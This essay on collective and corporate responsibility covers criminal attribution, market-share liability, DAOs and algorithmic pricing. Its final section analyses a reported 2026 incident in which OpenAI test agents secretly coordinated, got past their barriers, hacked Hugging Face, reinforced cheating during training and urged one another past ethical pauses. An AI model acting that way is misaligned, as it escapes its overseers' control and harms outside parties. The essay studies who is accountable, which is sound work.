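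For other crimes, Parliament still required a guilty person but widened the range of people who count. Section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, headed *Attributing criminal liability for economic crimes to certain bodies*, makes an organisation guilty of certain economic crimes if a senior manager commits them while acting within the scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to run them. By February 2026, no publicised case had used the rule, according to Clifford Chance's *Major changes to corporate criminal liability in the UK* (2026).

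Parliament extended the rule anyway, and since 29 June 2026 section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has applied it to every criminal offence. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) notes that the rule depends on a manager's real influence rather than their job title, and that a company can be guilty even when it was the victim of the manager's crime. Hargreaves's *Section 250* (2026) points out that good compliance procedures are no defence. The older doctrine remains available as an alternative.

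A regional director at Tesco might well count as a senior manager under the new rule, but the manager of one shop among several hundred probably wouldn't. The rule still requires one person to commit the whole offence. If five senior managers each know an innocent-looking part of a fraud, and none knows enough to be guilty, section 250 doesn't make the company guilty.

### Adding up what employees know

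In American federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime that any employee, however junior, commits in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. But this rule also requires one person with a guilty mind. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) gives an example in which one employee certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. A colleague knows about a conflict but not about the certification. The company has made a false statement, but neither employee has knowingly lied.

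Some courts have dealt with such cases by adding the employees' knowledge together. The best-known example concerns a law that required banks to report any cash transaction above $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, went to the same branch of the Bank of New England and handed a teller between two and four cheques. Each cheque was for less than $10,000, but he left each time with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until a grand jury began investigating.

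The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, then "the bank knows them all". The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts, although McDonough and two head tellers were acquitted. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1st Cir. 1987). It reasoned that large companies divide their work into small pieces, so without this rule they could plead ignorance of what their employees collectively knew.

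To convict the bank, the jury had to find that it knew about the duty and that the offence was wilful. The judge said they could find wilfulness if an employee had wilfully failed to report or if the bank as an organisation had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. There was evidence for both. A teller testified that a head teller had deliberately not reported a withdrawal because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff also suspected that McDonough was a bookmaker trying to avoid the reports, but they did not ask whether they should report him.

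Nyquist and colleagues, whose law firm defends companies, read the decision as resting on the head teller, which would make the combined knowledge unnecessary. Their reading leaves out the appeals court's other holding, that the jury could have found flagrant indifference in the staff's failure to ask questions. Such a finding wouldn't depend on one guilty employee.

Critics think that adding up employees' knowledge makes companies guilty of honest mistakes. Elliott, in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, imagines an employee at a tax preparation firm who unknowingly files a false return while the one colleague who knew the truth is home sick. If the firm knows whatever any employee knows, it has knowingly filed a false return. Diamantis, in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, distinguishes having information from knowing something. A person looking at a list of numbers has all the information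 needed to work out the total, but doesn't know the total until they add the numbers up.

The distinction fits List's account of agency, in which a belief must help guide what an agent does. If nobody in the tax firm puts the two facts together, the combined fact can't guide what the firm does. A better reason to hold the firm liable would be that it had no sensible way to bring the facts together.

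The D.C. Circuit (2010), another federal appeals court, took a similar view in a civil fraud case. A company advising the US nuclear regulator on recycling radioactive material had certified that it had no conflicts of interest, but it was also working for businesses involved in that recycling. The trial judge told the jury to treat the knowledge of all the company's employees as one pool. The appeals court threw out the fraud verdict because this instruction let the jury find fraud by combining "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" held by people who might never have spoken to each other. The court added that companies could not escape liability by arranging to stay ignorant, because the fraud statute already covered deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth.

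American prosecutors seem to be moving away from the doctrine too. According to Nyquist and colleagues, Justice Department officials said in late 2025 that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they also have enough evidence to charge an individual. The officials left room for exceptions, and a later administration could reverse the policy. AlphaGalileo reports that the legal scholar Sarch would keep the doctrine for extreme cases in which a company deliberately splits up information so that no employee understands the crime. In those cases, somebody did decide to keep everyone else from understanding it.

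### Blaming the organisation's arrangements

Australia's federal Criminal Code lets a court consider a company's culture as well as its managers. If a crime requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, the company is at fault if it "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the crime. Prosecutors can prove this by showing that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required obeying it. Culture includes attitudes, policies, rules and practices, either across the company or in the part where the crime took place. A court can consider whether the employee who committed the crime had good reason to think that a senior manager would have allowed it.

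These provisions suit the telephone sales company described earlier. Its ranking of sellers rewarded lying and nobody checked the calls, so a court could find that the company had tolerated fraud. Elliott discusses a similar idea from William Black, who identified businesses whose structure leads them to commit fraud without their staff ever agreeing to it.

Lawyers disagree about whether a company can be at fault under these provisions when none of its employees is. Eric Colvin argues that it can, because the fault may lie in the culture alone. The Attorney-General's Department's official guide, *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, takes the opposite view. In its example, a crane driver at a construction company with poor safety standards breaches those standards and kills a colleague. The company could be guilty of manslaughter, but if its culture could count as an intention to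 kill, nothing would distinguish manslaughter from murder. The guide concludes that somebody in the company must have the guilty state of mind, although it can be the most junior person. In the sales company, the sellers who knowingly lied would meet this requirement.

The Attorney-General's Department's *12.4 Negligence* explains that, under Australian law, a company can be negligent even if no individual was, provided that its conduct fell far short of a reasonable standard when "viewed as a whole". Failure to provide adequate systems for passing information to the people who need it can be evidence of this. The Bank of New England had complained that the trial judge's instruction allowed the jury to convict it for a poor communications network. In Australia, a poor network can be grounds for conviction, but for a crime of negligence rather than knowledge. This seems a more honest way to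 describe the fault, because it avoids pretending that the company knew something nobody had worked out.

Prosecutors have made little use of these rules. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that federal prosecutors began only 13 cases against companies under the Criminal Code in the ten years to June 2019. About 65% of the legislation the commission reviewed excluded the Code's rules on corporate fault, according to JD Supra's *Rebalancing Criminal and Civil Regulation*, and the commission knew of only one case that had relied on the culture provisions. So there is little evidence about whether these rules change how companies behave.

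Britain has a simpler rule for some crimes. Since September 2025, a large organisation has been guilty of an offence if an employee or agent commits fraud to benefit it, even if no senior person knew. The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Section 250 has no such defence for companies that try to prevent crime.

### Sharing a loss when nobody can prove who caused it

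In a civil case, the person suing usually has to prove that a particular defendant caused the harm. Sometimes this is impossible. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California carelessly fired towards a companion at the same moment, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't show whose gun it came from. The state's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he hadn't fired the shot. Since neither could, the court held both jointly and severally liable, meaning the victim could collect the full amount from either of them. A defendant who pays more than their share can then try to recover the excess from the others.

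*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) raised the same problem on a much larger scale. For about three decades, doctors had prescribed the drug DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. Some of their daughters developed cancer or other abnormalities many years later. Around 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and Judith Sindell couldn't find out which one had made her mother's pills. Both hunters had been sued in the earlier case, but Sindell sued only a few of the companies, and the one responsible might not have been among them.

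The California Supreme Court voted four to three to let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each company would be liable for a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills her mother took. In 1988, the court clarified that each company owes only its own share, even if another can't pay.

Suppose the damages are $1,000,000. Companies A, B and C had 40%, 30% and 20% of the market, and the victim can't find the makers of the other 10%. The table compares this rule with joint and several liability, assuming that under the latter the companies divide the damages among themselves in proportion to their market shares.

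| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | $444,000 | $333,000 | $222,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint and several, B bankrupt | $667,000 | $0 | $333,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Market share | $400,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $900,000 |
| Market share, B bankrupt | $400,000 | $0 | $200,000 | $600,000 |

Under the market-share rule, the victim bears the risk that some makers are missing or bankrupt, but no company pays for much more than the harm its own products probably caused. If 1,000 women each suffered $1,000,000 of harm and A had 40% of the market, A's pills probably injured about 400 of them. A pays 40% of the damages in all 1,000 cases, or $400 million in total, about what it would have paid if every victim had known who made her pills.

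The calculation depends on all the pills being equally dangerous. Suppose instead that five companies have equal shares of a market, and each company's product does $20 million of harm. One company could halve the harm from its product by spending $5 million. That would prevent $10 million of harm, but under market-share liability the company would save only a fifth of that, or $2 million, so it would lose money by making its product safer. This is a good reason to limit the rule to products that are practically identical.

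Many American states have refused to adopt market-share liability. New York went further than California in 1989, when its highest court held that a DES maker could be liable even if it proved that it hadn't made the pills the victim's mother took. The ruling weakens the link between paying and causing harm in any single case, although each maker's total payments can still roughly match the total harm it caused.

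Both rules still require wrongdoing. The hunters were careless, and Sindell alleged that each company had sold a drug it should have known was dangerous. The rules help a plaintiff when several people acted wrongly and nobody can tell which of them did the damage, but not when everyone acted reasonably and the harm came from the combination of their actions.

### Organisations without leaders

Some groups have tried to do without managers. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, runs its affairs through a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. Members vote with digital tokens on proposals, such as how to spend the group's money, and programs on the blockchain can carry out the results automatically. A DAO may have no directors, no office and no list of its members' real names.

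An unregistered group can sometimes still be taken to court, because a group can have a legal form without registering. In American law, two or more people who run a business for profit as co-owners are normally a general partnership, whether or not they meant to form one, and each partner is personally liable for all of the partnership's debts. A group with a common purpose can also be an unincorporated association, which can be sued under its name.

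The first important test came from a trading platform whose founders handed control in 2021 to a DAO later called Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such trading in the United States, sued the DAO in 2022. It alleged that the platform was illegal and that the founders had hoped a DAO would be beyond the agency's reach. The CFTC delivered the papers through the DAO's online help chat and discussion forum. A federal judge in California accepted this method of delivery and held that the DAO was an unincorporated association. Nobody appeared on the DAO's behalf, so the CFTC won by default in June 2023. The judge ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

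The commission counted token holders as members if they had voted on how to run the platform, so someone with a few tokens who voted on a minor question could be a member, while a rich investor who never voted would not. One of the commissioners, Summer Mersinger, dissented partly because she thought voting was an arbitrary basis for personal liability and would discourage people from taking part.

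In November 2024, another federal judge in California considered Lido DAO, which lets people pool their cryptocurrency to earn rewards for helping to run the Ethereum blockchain. Andrew Samuels had bought Lido's tokens on an exchange and lost money, and he argued that Lido should have registered them as securities. Lido's side argued that it wasn't an entity that could be sued. The judge let the case continue, holding that Lido was a general partnership if Samuels's account was true. Three investment firms that had allegedly taken an active part in running Lido could be partners, but the judge dismissed the claim against a fourth because Samuels hadn't alleged enough involvement.

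Both judges could apply the law to a leaderless organisation because its members had joined a common enterprise. The grain traders in the famine example shared no business or property, so this reasoning wouldn't make them partners. Partnership can also be harsh on members of a DAO. Someone with 0.1% of the votes could, in principle, owe all of a $1 million debt, despite having had almost no chance of changing the decision that led to it.

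Several American states now offer DAOs a legal form that protects their members from personal liability. Wyoming has allowed DAOs to register as limited liability companies since 2021. In 2024 it added a form for non-profit DAOs with at least 100 members, who aren't liable for the DAO's debts just because they belong to it. This protection means that anyone a DAO harms can recover damages only from the DAO's assets.

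### Prices that rise together

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on prices, but usually lets them charge the same high price if each chooses it independently. Suppose two petrol stations face each other on a remote road. At a low price, each earns $500 a day. If both charge 10 cents more, each earns $800. A station that undercuts the other earns $1,000 on the first day, but its rival will match the lower price the next morning, and both will go back to earning $500. Undercutting gains $200 once and then loses $300 every day, so both stations can keep the high price without discussing it.

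Drivers pay as much as they would if the owners had met in secret. But section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on price-fixing, applies only to a "contract, combination ... or conspiracy". In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that people who sue under it must allege more than parallel behaviour. European Union law also covers looser forms of coordination, but it requires some contact or understanding between the firms. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove coordination only if nothing else could plausibly explain them.

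The American lawyer Donald Turner gave an influential defence of this limit in 1962. A judge can order rivals to stop meeting, but it is hard to say what the two stations should be ordered to do. The judge could order each owner to set prices while ignoring how the other would respond, but no sensible business does that. Otherwise the court would have to set the price itself, as a regulator would. Turner's argument is a good reason not to punish the owners, but it doesn't show that drivers were unharmed.

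Pricing software makes this gap more important. The law is easiest to apply when people agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement. In 2015, a man pleaded guilty in the United States to doing this with rival sellers of posters on Amazon.

Liability is harder to assign when competitors all take advice from the same program. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The department alleged that landlords shared private information about their rents through the software, which then helped them keep rents high. In November 2025, it proposed a settlement that would restrict how RealPage uses competitors' private data. But in August 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had separately licensed the same pricing software. The court held that the licences didn't restrain competition just because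 several rivals had bought the same product. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement, or coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. The law makes it easier to bring a case, but using the same software still doesn't by itself prove an agreement.

The hardest case arises when separate programs learn to keep prices high without sharing anything. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simulated pricing programs can learn by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price. When one program cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The programs did not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to collude. If firms used such programs without knowing what they would learn, a court would have trouble finding any agreement between the firms.

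The petrol station owners understand what they are doing, but when learning programs set prices, perhaps nobody understands what is happening until someone studies the prices. A legislature could regulate which data or methods pricing programs may use, as the RealPage settlement does for one company. This would change the conditions under which high prices emerge, and no one would have to prove that the firms agreed to them.

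### Paying without fault

The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. European countries have had a common rule of this kind since 1985, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software whether it is part of a device or runs on a remote server. It does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. Products on the market before that date stay under the old rules.

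Suppose a company updates its home heating controllers, and the update switches off a safety feature and causes a fire that burns down a family's house. Under the new directive, the family has to prove that the controller was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They don't have to show that any programmer was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. The company remains liable for defects that arise after the sale if they come from updates under its control, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

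Victims often can't see how a program works, so the directive helps them prove their case. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely but the case is too technically complex for them to prove it. Companies can try to rebut these presumptions.

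Under the directive, a court assessing whether a product is defective must also consider the effect of the product's ability to learn after it goes on sale. The preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that nobody chose the behaviour. It may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, although member states can remove this defence in some circumstances.

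The directive covers death, injury, damage to psychological health, and the loss of private property or data, but not purely financial losses. Victims can claim only if a business made or supplied the product. Nobody manufactured the antibiotic-resistant bacteria in the hospital, so the directive gives the patients' families no claim for the bacteria themselves.

### Fairness, deterrence and compensation

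These rules have different purposes, and a rule that serves one of them well may serve another badly.

| Rule | Fairness | Deterrence | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senior manager's guilt | Requires a guilty person, but may punish a careful company | Weak if responsibility is spread out | Usually little: fines go to the state |
| Combined knowledge | Can punish honest failures to communicate | Encourages firms to share information internally | Usually little in criminal cases |
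| Corporate culture | Looks at what the company could change | Could be strong, but prosecutors rarely use it | Usually little |
| Joint and several liability | One defendant may pay for others | Strong for defendants who can pay | Full if any defendant can pay |
| Market-share liability | Roughly fair over many cases | Weak if some products are safer than others | Partial if some makers are missing |
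| Partnership in a DAO | Harsh on members with little influence | May discourage voting | Good if members are rich and identifiable |
| Price-fixing rules | Spare firms that act separately | None for high prices without an agreement | None without an agreement |
| Strict product liability | Charges careful producers too | Strong for the harms it covers | Good for the harms it covers |

The need to find a guilty mind greatly weakens deterrence. Suppose a company could spend $300,000 to remove a 5% chance of an accident that would do $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000, so the precaution is worth its cost. A company that always has to pay for the harm will take it. But if prosecutors can find a guilty senior manager after only one accident in five, a $10 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000. The fine would have to exceed $30 million for the precaution to save the company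 money.

Strict liability avoids this problem, but it would be an unfair basis for prison or public condemnation because it applies to people who did nothing wrong. It is easier to defend as a way of deciding who should pay for a loss. Someone has to pay for the house fire, and the heating company is better able than one family to prevent such fires and can spread the cost across its customers.

None of these rules deals well with the 1,000 doctors who spread a resistant strain by prescribing antibiotics for colds. They aren't a company or a partnership, and they made no agreement. A victim's family might try to divide the loss among them as in *Sindell*, but each DES victim's mother took pills that particular companies had made, whereas the doctors' prescriptions combined to make the strain common. The family would also have to show that each doctor was careless by the standards of the time.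 A health authority could do more by requiring a test before doctors prescribe certain antibiotics, since it could enforce that rule against any doctor who skipped the test, even if no patient had died.

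## Who answers for what a collective of AI agents does?

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were programs built on language models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was running them in internal tests of their hacking ability and meant them to work separately.

*The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) draws on a study by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research of an incident involving AI agents on OpenAI's network. The agents had found a place on the network where they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the intrusion. They developed conventions, divided up the work and followed coordinators.

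### Selection and delegation on the message board

The agents used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to tell one another what to do. According to Grinbaum, these conventions gained their force because agents copied one another's usage, and each copy made the usage more settled for the next agent. Support for a nest site spreads through a bee swarm in a similar way. But the evidence for copying is stronger than the evidence that rival conventions competed and lost. The agents had all learned what a veto is from human writing, so some may have arrived at the same usage independently.

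Other parts of the organisation came from deliberate delegation. The agent that helped set up the main board later handed its accumulated work to another agent, which became a major coordinator and assigned many tasks to others. Those agents often passed on parts of their tasks. This delegation is closer to the orders inside Coase's firm than to selection, although nobody had appointed the managers.

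Selection had also taken place earlier, in training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different behaviours, and those that score well become more likely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. OpenAI thinks the habit initially carried over from tasks on which it had allowed agents to work together. It also found that training had reinforced increasingly complex forms of cheating. People chose the scoring system but not the behaviour it favoured, as with the sales manager who ranked her staff by contracts signed.

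In early July, OpenAI's security staff accidentally erased the board when they rebuilt the service that held it. By 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks had built another. This suggests that the group didn't depend on any particular set of messages. The tendency to form a group must have come from something that the rebuilding left in place, such as the models' training or the tests themselves. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the main test. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the intrusion.

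### Authority without a leader

Grinbaum calls the collective "the Board" to distinguish it from the message board that its members used. The members produced the Board's conventions and commitments through thousands of small exchanges, and these then constrained the members as if they came from above. He calls this loop self-transcendence, and notes that queues and markets also constrain the people in them.

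In one case, an agent had promised to join an experiment that might end its own run. It wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning, but then tried to delay. Another agent reminded it of its commitment, and it decided to go ahead. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it thought its next step would do unauthorised harm to an outside company. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated the message as permission and continued.

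The Board therefore had authority in the sense that agents treated its demands as reasons to act, though not every agent obeyed and Grinbaum doesn't think this authority was legitimate. There was no single leader. The most visible coordinator wanted to delegate rather than control everything, and it wasn't the main coordinator of the Hugging Face intrusion. Projects continued after individual coordinators had gone. The Board had a changing membership and no unified procedure for making decisions. Grinbaum concludes that it was "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation".

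Grinbaum acknowledges two reasons for caution about this evidence. First, an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its behaviour. Second, the records include about 1,300 long transcripts, so the investigators relied on AI systems for much of the analysis, and nobody knows how typical the published exchanges are.

### Does the collective meet List's conditions?

List's definition requires an agent to have beliefs, goals and a capacity to act on both. The best evidence that the collective had something like a belief is a mistake. Agents told one another on the board that the test's scoring program would probably reject the answers most of them already had. This was wrong, but it led many of them to keep working on the intrusion, for no gain in score. The message represented how things were, guided what agents did and could be false. The mix of types in an evolving population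 doesn't have all three of these features.

It is harder to identify a goal. The agents started with different tasks, and only some gave theirs up to look for things that might help the group. They also got in one another's way, and one agent complained that others had ignored its side's requests to pause.

Grinbaum argues that we can't explain what an agent did from its original task alone, because other agents' assignments and commitments also influenced it. He is right, but the same is true of villagers who dig a well together, and List doesn't count them as one agent. Grinbaum's argument would establish that the collective is a single agent only if we couldn't make sense of its behaviour otherwise. The causal test described earlier could help, but nobody has applied it to this group. The accidental erasure of the board doesn't settle the question, because either one determined agent or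 hundreds of similar agents stuck on the same tasks would have built a new board.

List's conditions for responsibility are moral agency, relevant information and free choice. The collective had much of the relevant information, since some agents posted on the board that they objected to the intrusion. It also had the beginnings of a moral procedure. One agent suggested emailing a real person to ask for access to a dataset and invited the others to consent or veto, and another rejected the idea on ethical grounds.

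But no procedure made such judgments binding on the whole group. Some agents decided the intrusion was unethical and stayed out of it, while the rest carried on. These refusals may even have made the group harder to stop, because they left the work to willing agents. The collective therefore fails the condition of free choice for much the same reason as the grain market whose ethics tickets had no effect on the shipments. Whether any single agent met the conditions is a separate question. Some could explain what was wrong with the intrusion, but people disagree about whether a language model that gives a moral reason understands it.

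### The dispute over "rogue" agents

If the collective can't be blamed, OpenAI is the next candidate. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that talk of "rogue" agents draws investigators' attention to the models and away from the managers who decided how to run them. They regard the incident as a conventional failure of safeguards, and they list the warnings that came before and after the intrusion of 10–13 July:

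| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent was using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Did not shut anything down |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert led researchers to activity on the message board | Staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had gained extensive control of an internal service | Made partial fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July |
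| 19–20 July | OpenAI's own models were behind the intrusion | Shut down the research models on 23 July, but found a last copy running on 29 July |

OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. It describes the intrusion as involving "dangerous actions that no human directed", but admits that it ran the tests with reduced safeguards and that some early signals should have led to a faster response. It also says the people leading the response on 5 July didn't know about the message board, although another team had seen an agent using one in May. As in the Bank of New England case, different employees held different pieces of the relevant knowledge. Under Australia's rules on corporate negligence, that could count against a company.

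The collective behaviour was arguably hard to foresee. OpenAI had tested the barriers around the agents, but the agents got past them by using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI discovered only during its investigation that agents had sometimes found their own ways to communicate in training. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, wrote in late July that OpenAI apparently didn't know about the intrusion until about a week after it happened.

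But CNAS also quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents "have been happening for a while". Grinbaum cites experiments published in 2025 in which language-model agents developed shared conventions that nobody had given them. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring agents' written reasoning, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI says the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using lessons from the incident.

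As with the sales manager, OpenAI's responsibility depends on whether it could foresee the kind of harm, even though it could hardly have predicted that the agents would attack Hugging Face in particular. By 7 July, people at OpenAI had seen agents communicating without permission, reaching the internet and taking control of an internal service. Further harm of this kind was foreseeable when the tests resumed, so the case against OpenAI is much stronger for resuming them than for failing to act in May.

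Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they say that a model's outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". OpenAI's decisions don't explain why the agents adopted one convention rather than another, or why some refused to take part. But the paper's case against OpenAI doesn't depend on this claim, because OpenAI can be to blame for letting the agents continue even if they pursued goals that nobody gave them.

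### Where the official inquiries stand

In October 2026, the European Commission sent OpenAI a request for information. By early December, it was assessing the reply and might open a formal investigation that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had also questioned Anthropic, whose Claude model attacked three organisations during tests. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, but it exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether the Commission can apply it to incidents during testing.

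In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has subpoenaed both companies (Curi 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). California's attorney general opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and later served a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Delaware's Department of Justice has served one too (Baker 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Nguyen and colleagues also list inquiries by the attorneys general of Alabama, Montana and Florida.

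Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and called it reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). He criticised the decisions for which OpenAI is easiest to blame. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, responded without suing. He demanded $100 million and the public release of the agents' records, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

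### Matthias's responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias started the debate about responsibility gaps in AI with a 2004 paper, *The responsibility gap*. He argued that we can hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning while in use may follow rules that its maker didn't write and can't foresee. In one of his examples, a lift system learns the traffic patterns of its building and one day leaves a passenger stranded. Neither the maker nor the operator had enough control to be responsible, and it makes no sense to blame the machine. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

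Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that most robots act as partners under human supervision, so we should look for responsibility among the people who supervise them and can switch them off. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argued that holding someone responsible includes several practices, such as asking for reasons and demanding change, and that some of these still work when ordinary blame doesn't.

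Others accept that responsibility gaps exist but disagree about what they are. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished gaps in blame, in people's ability to explain a system to those it affects, in officials' ability to answer to the public, and in engineers' awareness of their duty to prevent harm. A company could close one and leave the others open. John Danaher argued in 2022 that a gap can be welcome when every option is tragic, because it spares people some of the burden of choosing.

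Matthias's argument is weak when a maker knows a machine is unpredictable but can still stop it. Not knowing what the machine will do next is then a reason to watch it closely. Like the accountability theorem, the argument concludes too quickly that a machine's unpredictability limits human responsibility. OpenAI's staff could have kept the tests switched off on 7 July without understanding how the agents had organised themselves.

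A gap in responsibility is more plausible when agents from several companies interact. Each company might test its own agents in isolation, find nothing wrong, and be unable to see what the agents do together.

### Liability agreed in advance

List proposes in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents or an arrangement transfers liability to someone else. A person or company would accept that liability before the system starts work, and victims wouldn't have to show which agent did the damage or what its maker could have foreseen.

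The terms would have to cover mixed groups. Suppose company A runs 900 agents and company B runs 300, and together the agents do $4 million of damage to a third company. If A and B have each agreed to pay only for harm their own agents cause, the victim has to separate the contributions of 1,200 agents that were copying one another. If they have accepted joint and several liability, the victim avoids that problem, and A and B can divide the cost between themselves, perhaps in proportion to their numbers of agents, with A paying $3 million and B paying $1 million.

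Legislators or courts could impose a similar duty without the companies' agreement. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous* suggests treating advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity because nobody can remove all the risk. American courts treat blasting with explosives this way, and people who do it generally have to pay for the harm it causes even if they were careful. The EU's new product liability rules wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, because the rules compensate individuals rather than companies, and because OpenAI had not put its research model on the market.

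### Treating the collective like a firm

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, December 2025) warns that very capable AI might first appear as a network of cooperating agents rather than a single system. It suggests borrowing from company law, which can treat many people as one entity when assigning liability. Courts could then hold the collective liable without having to identify the agent at fault.

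This would suit a team that people set up on purpose, with a fixed membership, money set aside for damages and a human representative. The collective at OpenAI had none of these, and it existed because agents had broken the rules meant to keep them apart. A court could declare it a legal entity, but Hugging Face would then have a claim against something with no assets. The companies behind a planned collective could also use its legal form to limit their liability, as members of some DAOs can. A legislature could prevent this by keeping the owners liable for whatever the collective couldn't pay.

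### Tracing actions to agents and owners

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes systems to link an agent's actions to a person or company. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes enforcing published rules on groups of agents and keeping a log that nobody can alter. Such records would have helped Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected its own models to it. But agents that break other rules may also remove their identification, so the networks they use would have to keep the records too.

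Records can't establish who deserves blame. They might show that one coordinator assigned hundreds of tasks, but Grinbaum warns that people looking for a culprit may single out a visible leader that wasn't the main source of the collective's actions. He also worries that if people blame the collective itself, the humans who designed and supervised the system will face less scrutiny. Investigators therefore also need records of human decisions, including who saw each alert and who approved restarting the tests.

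Someone also has to read the records in time and have the power to act on them. Since the incident, OpenAI has been writing clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
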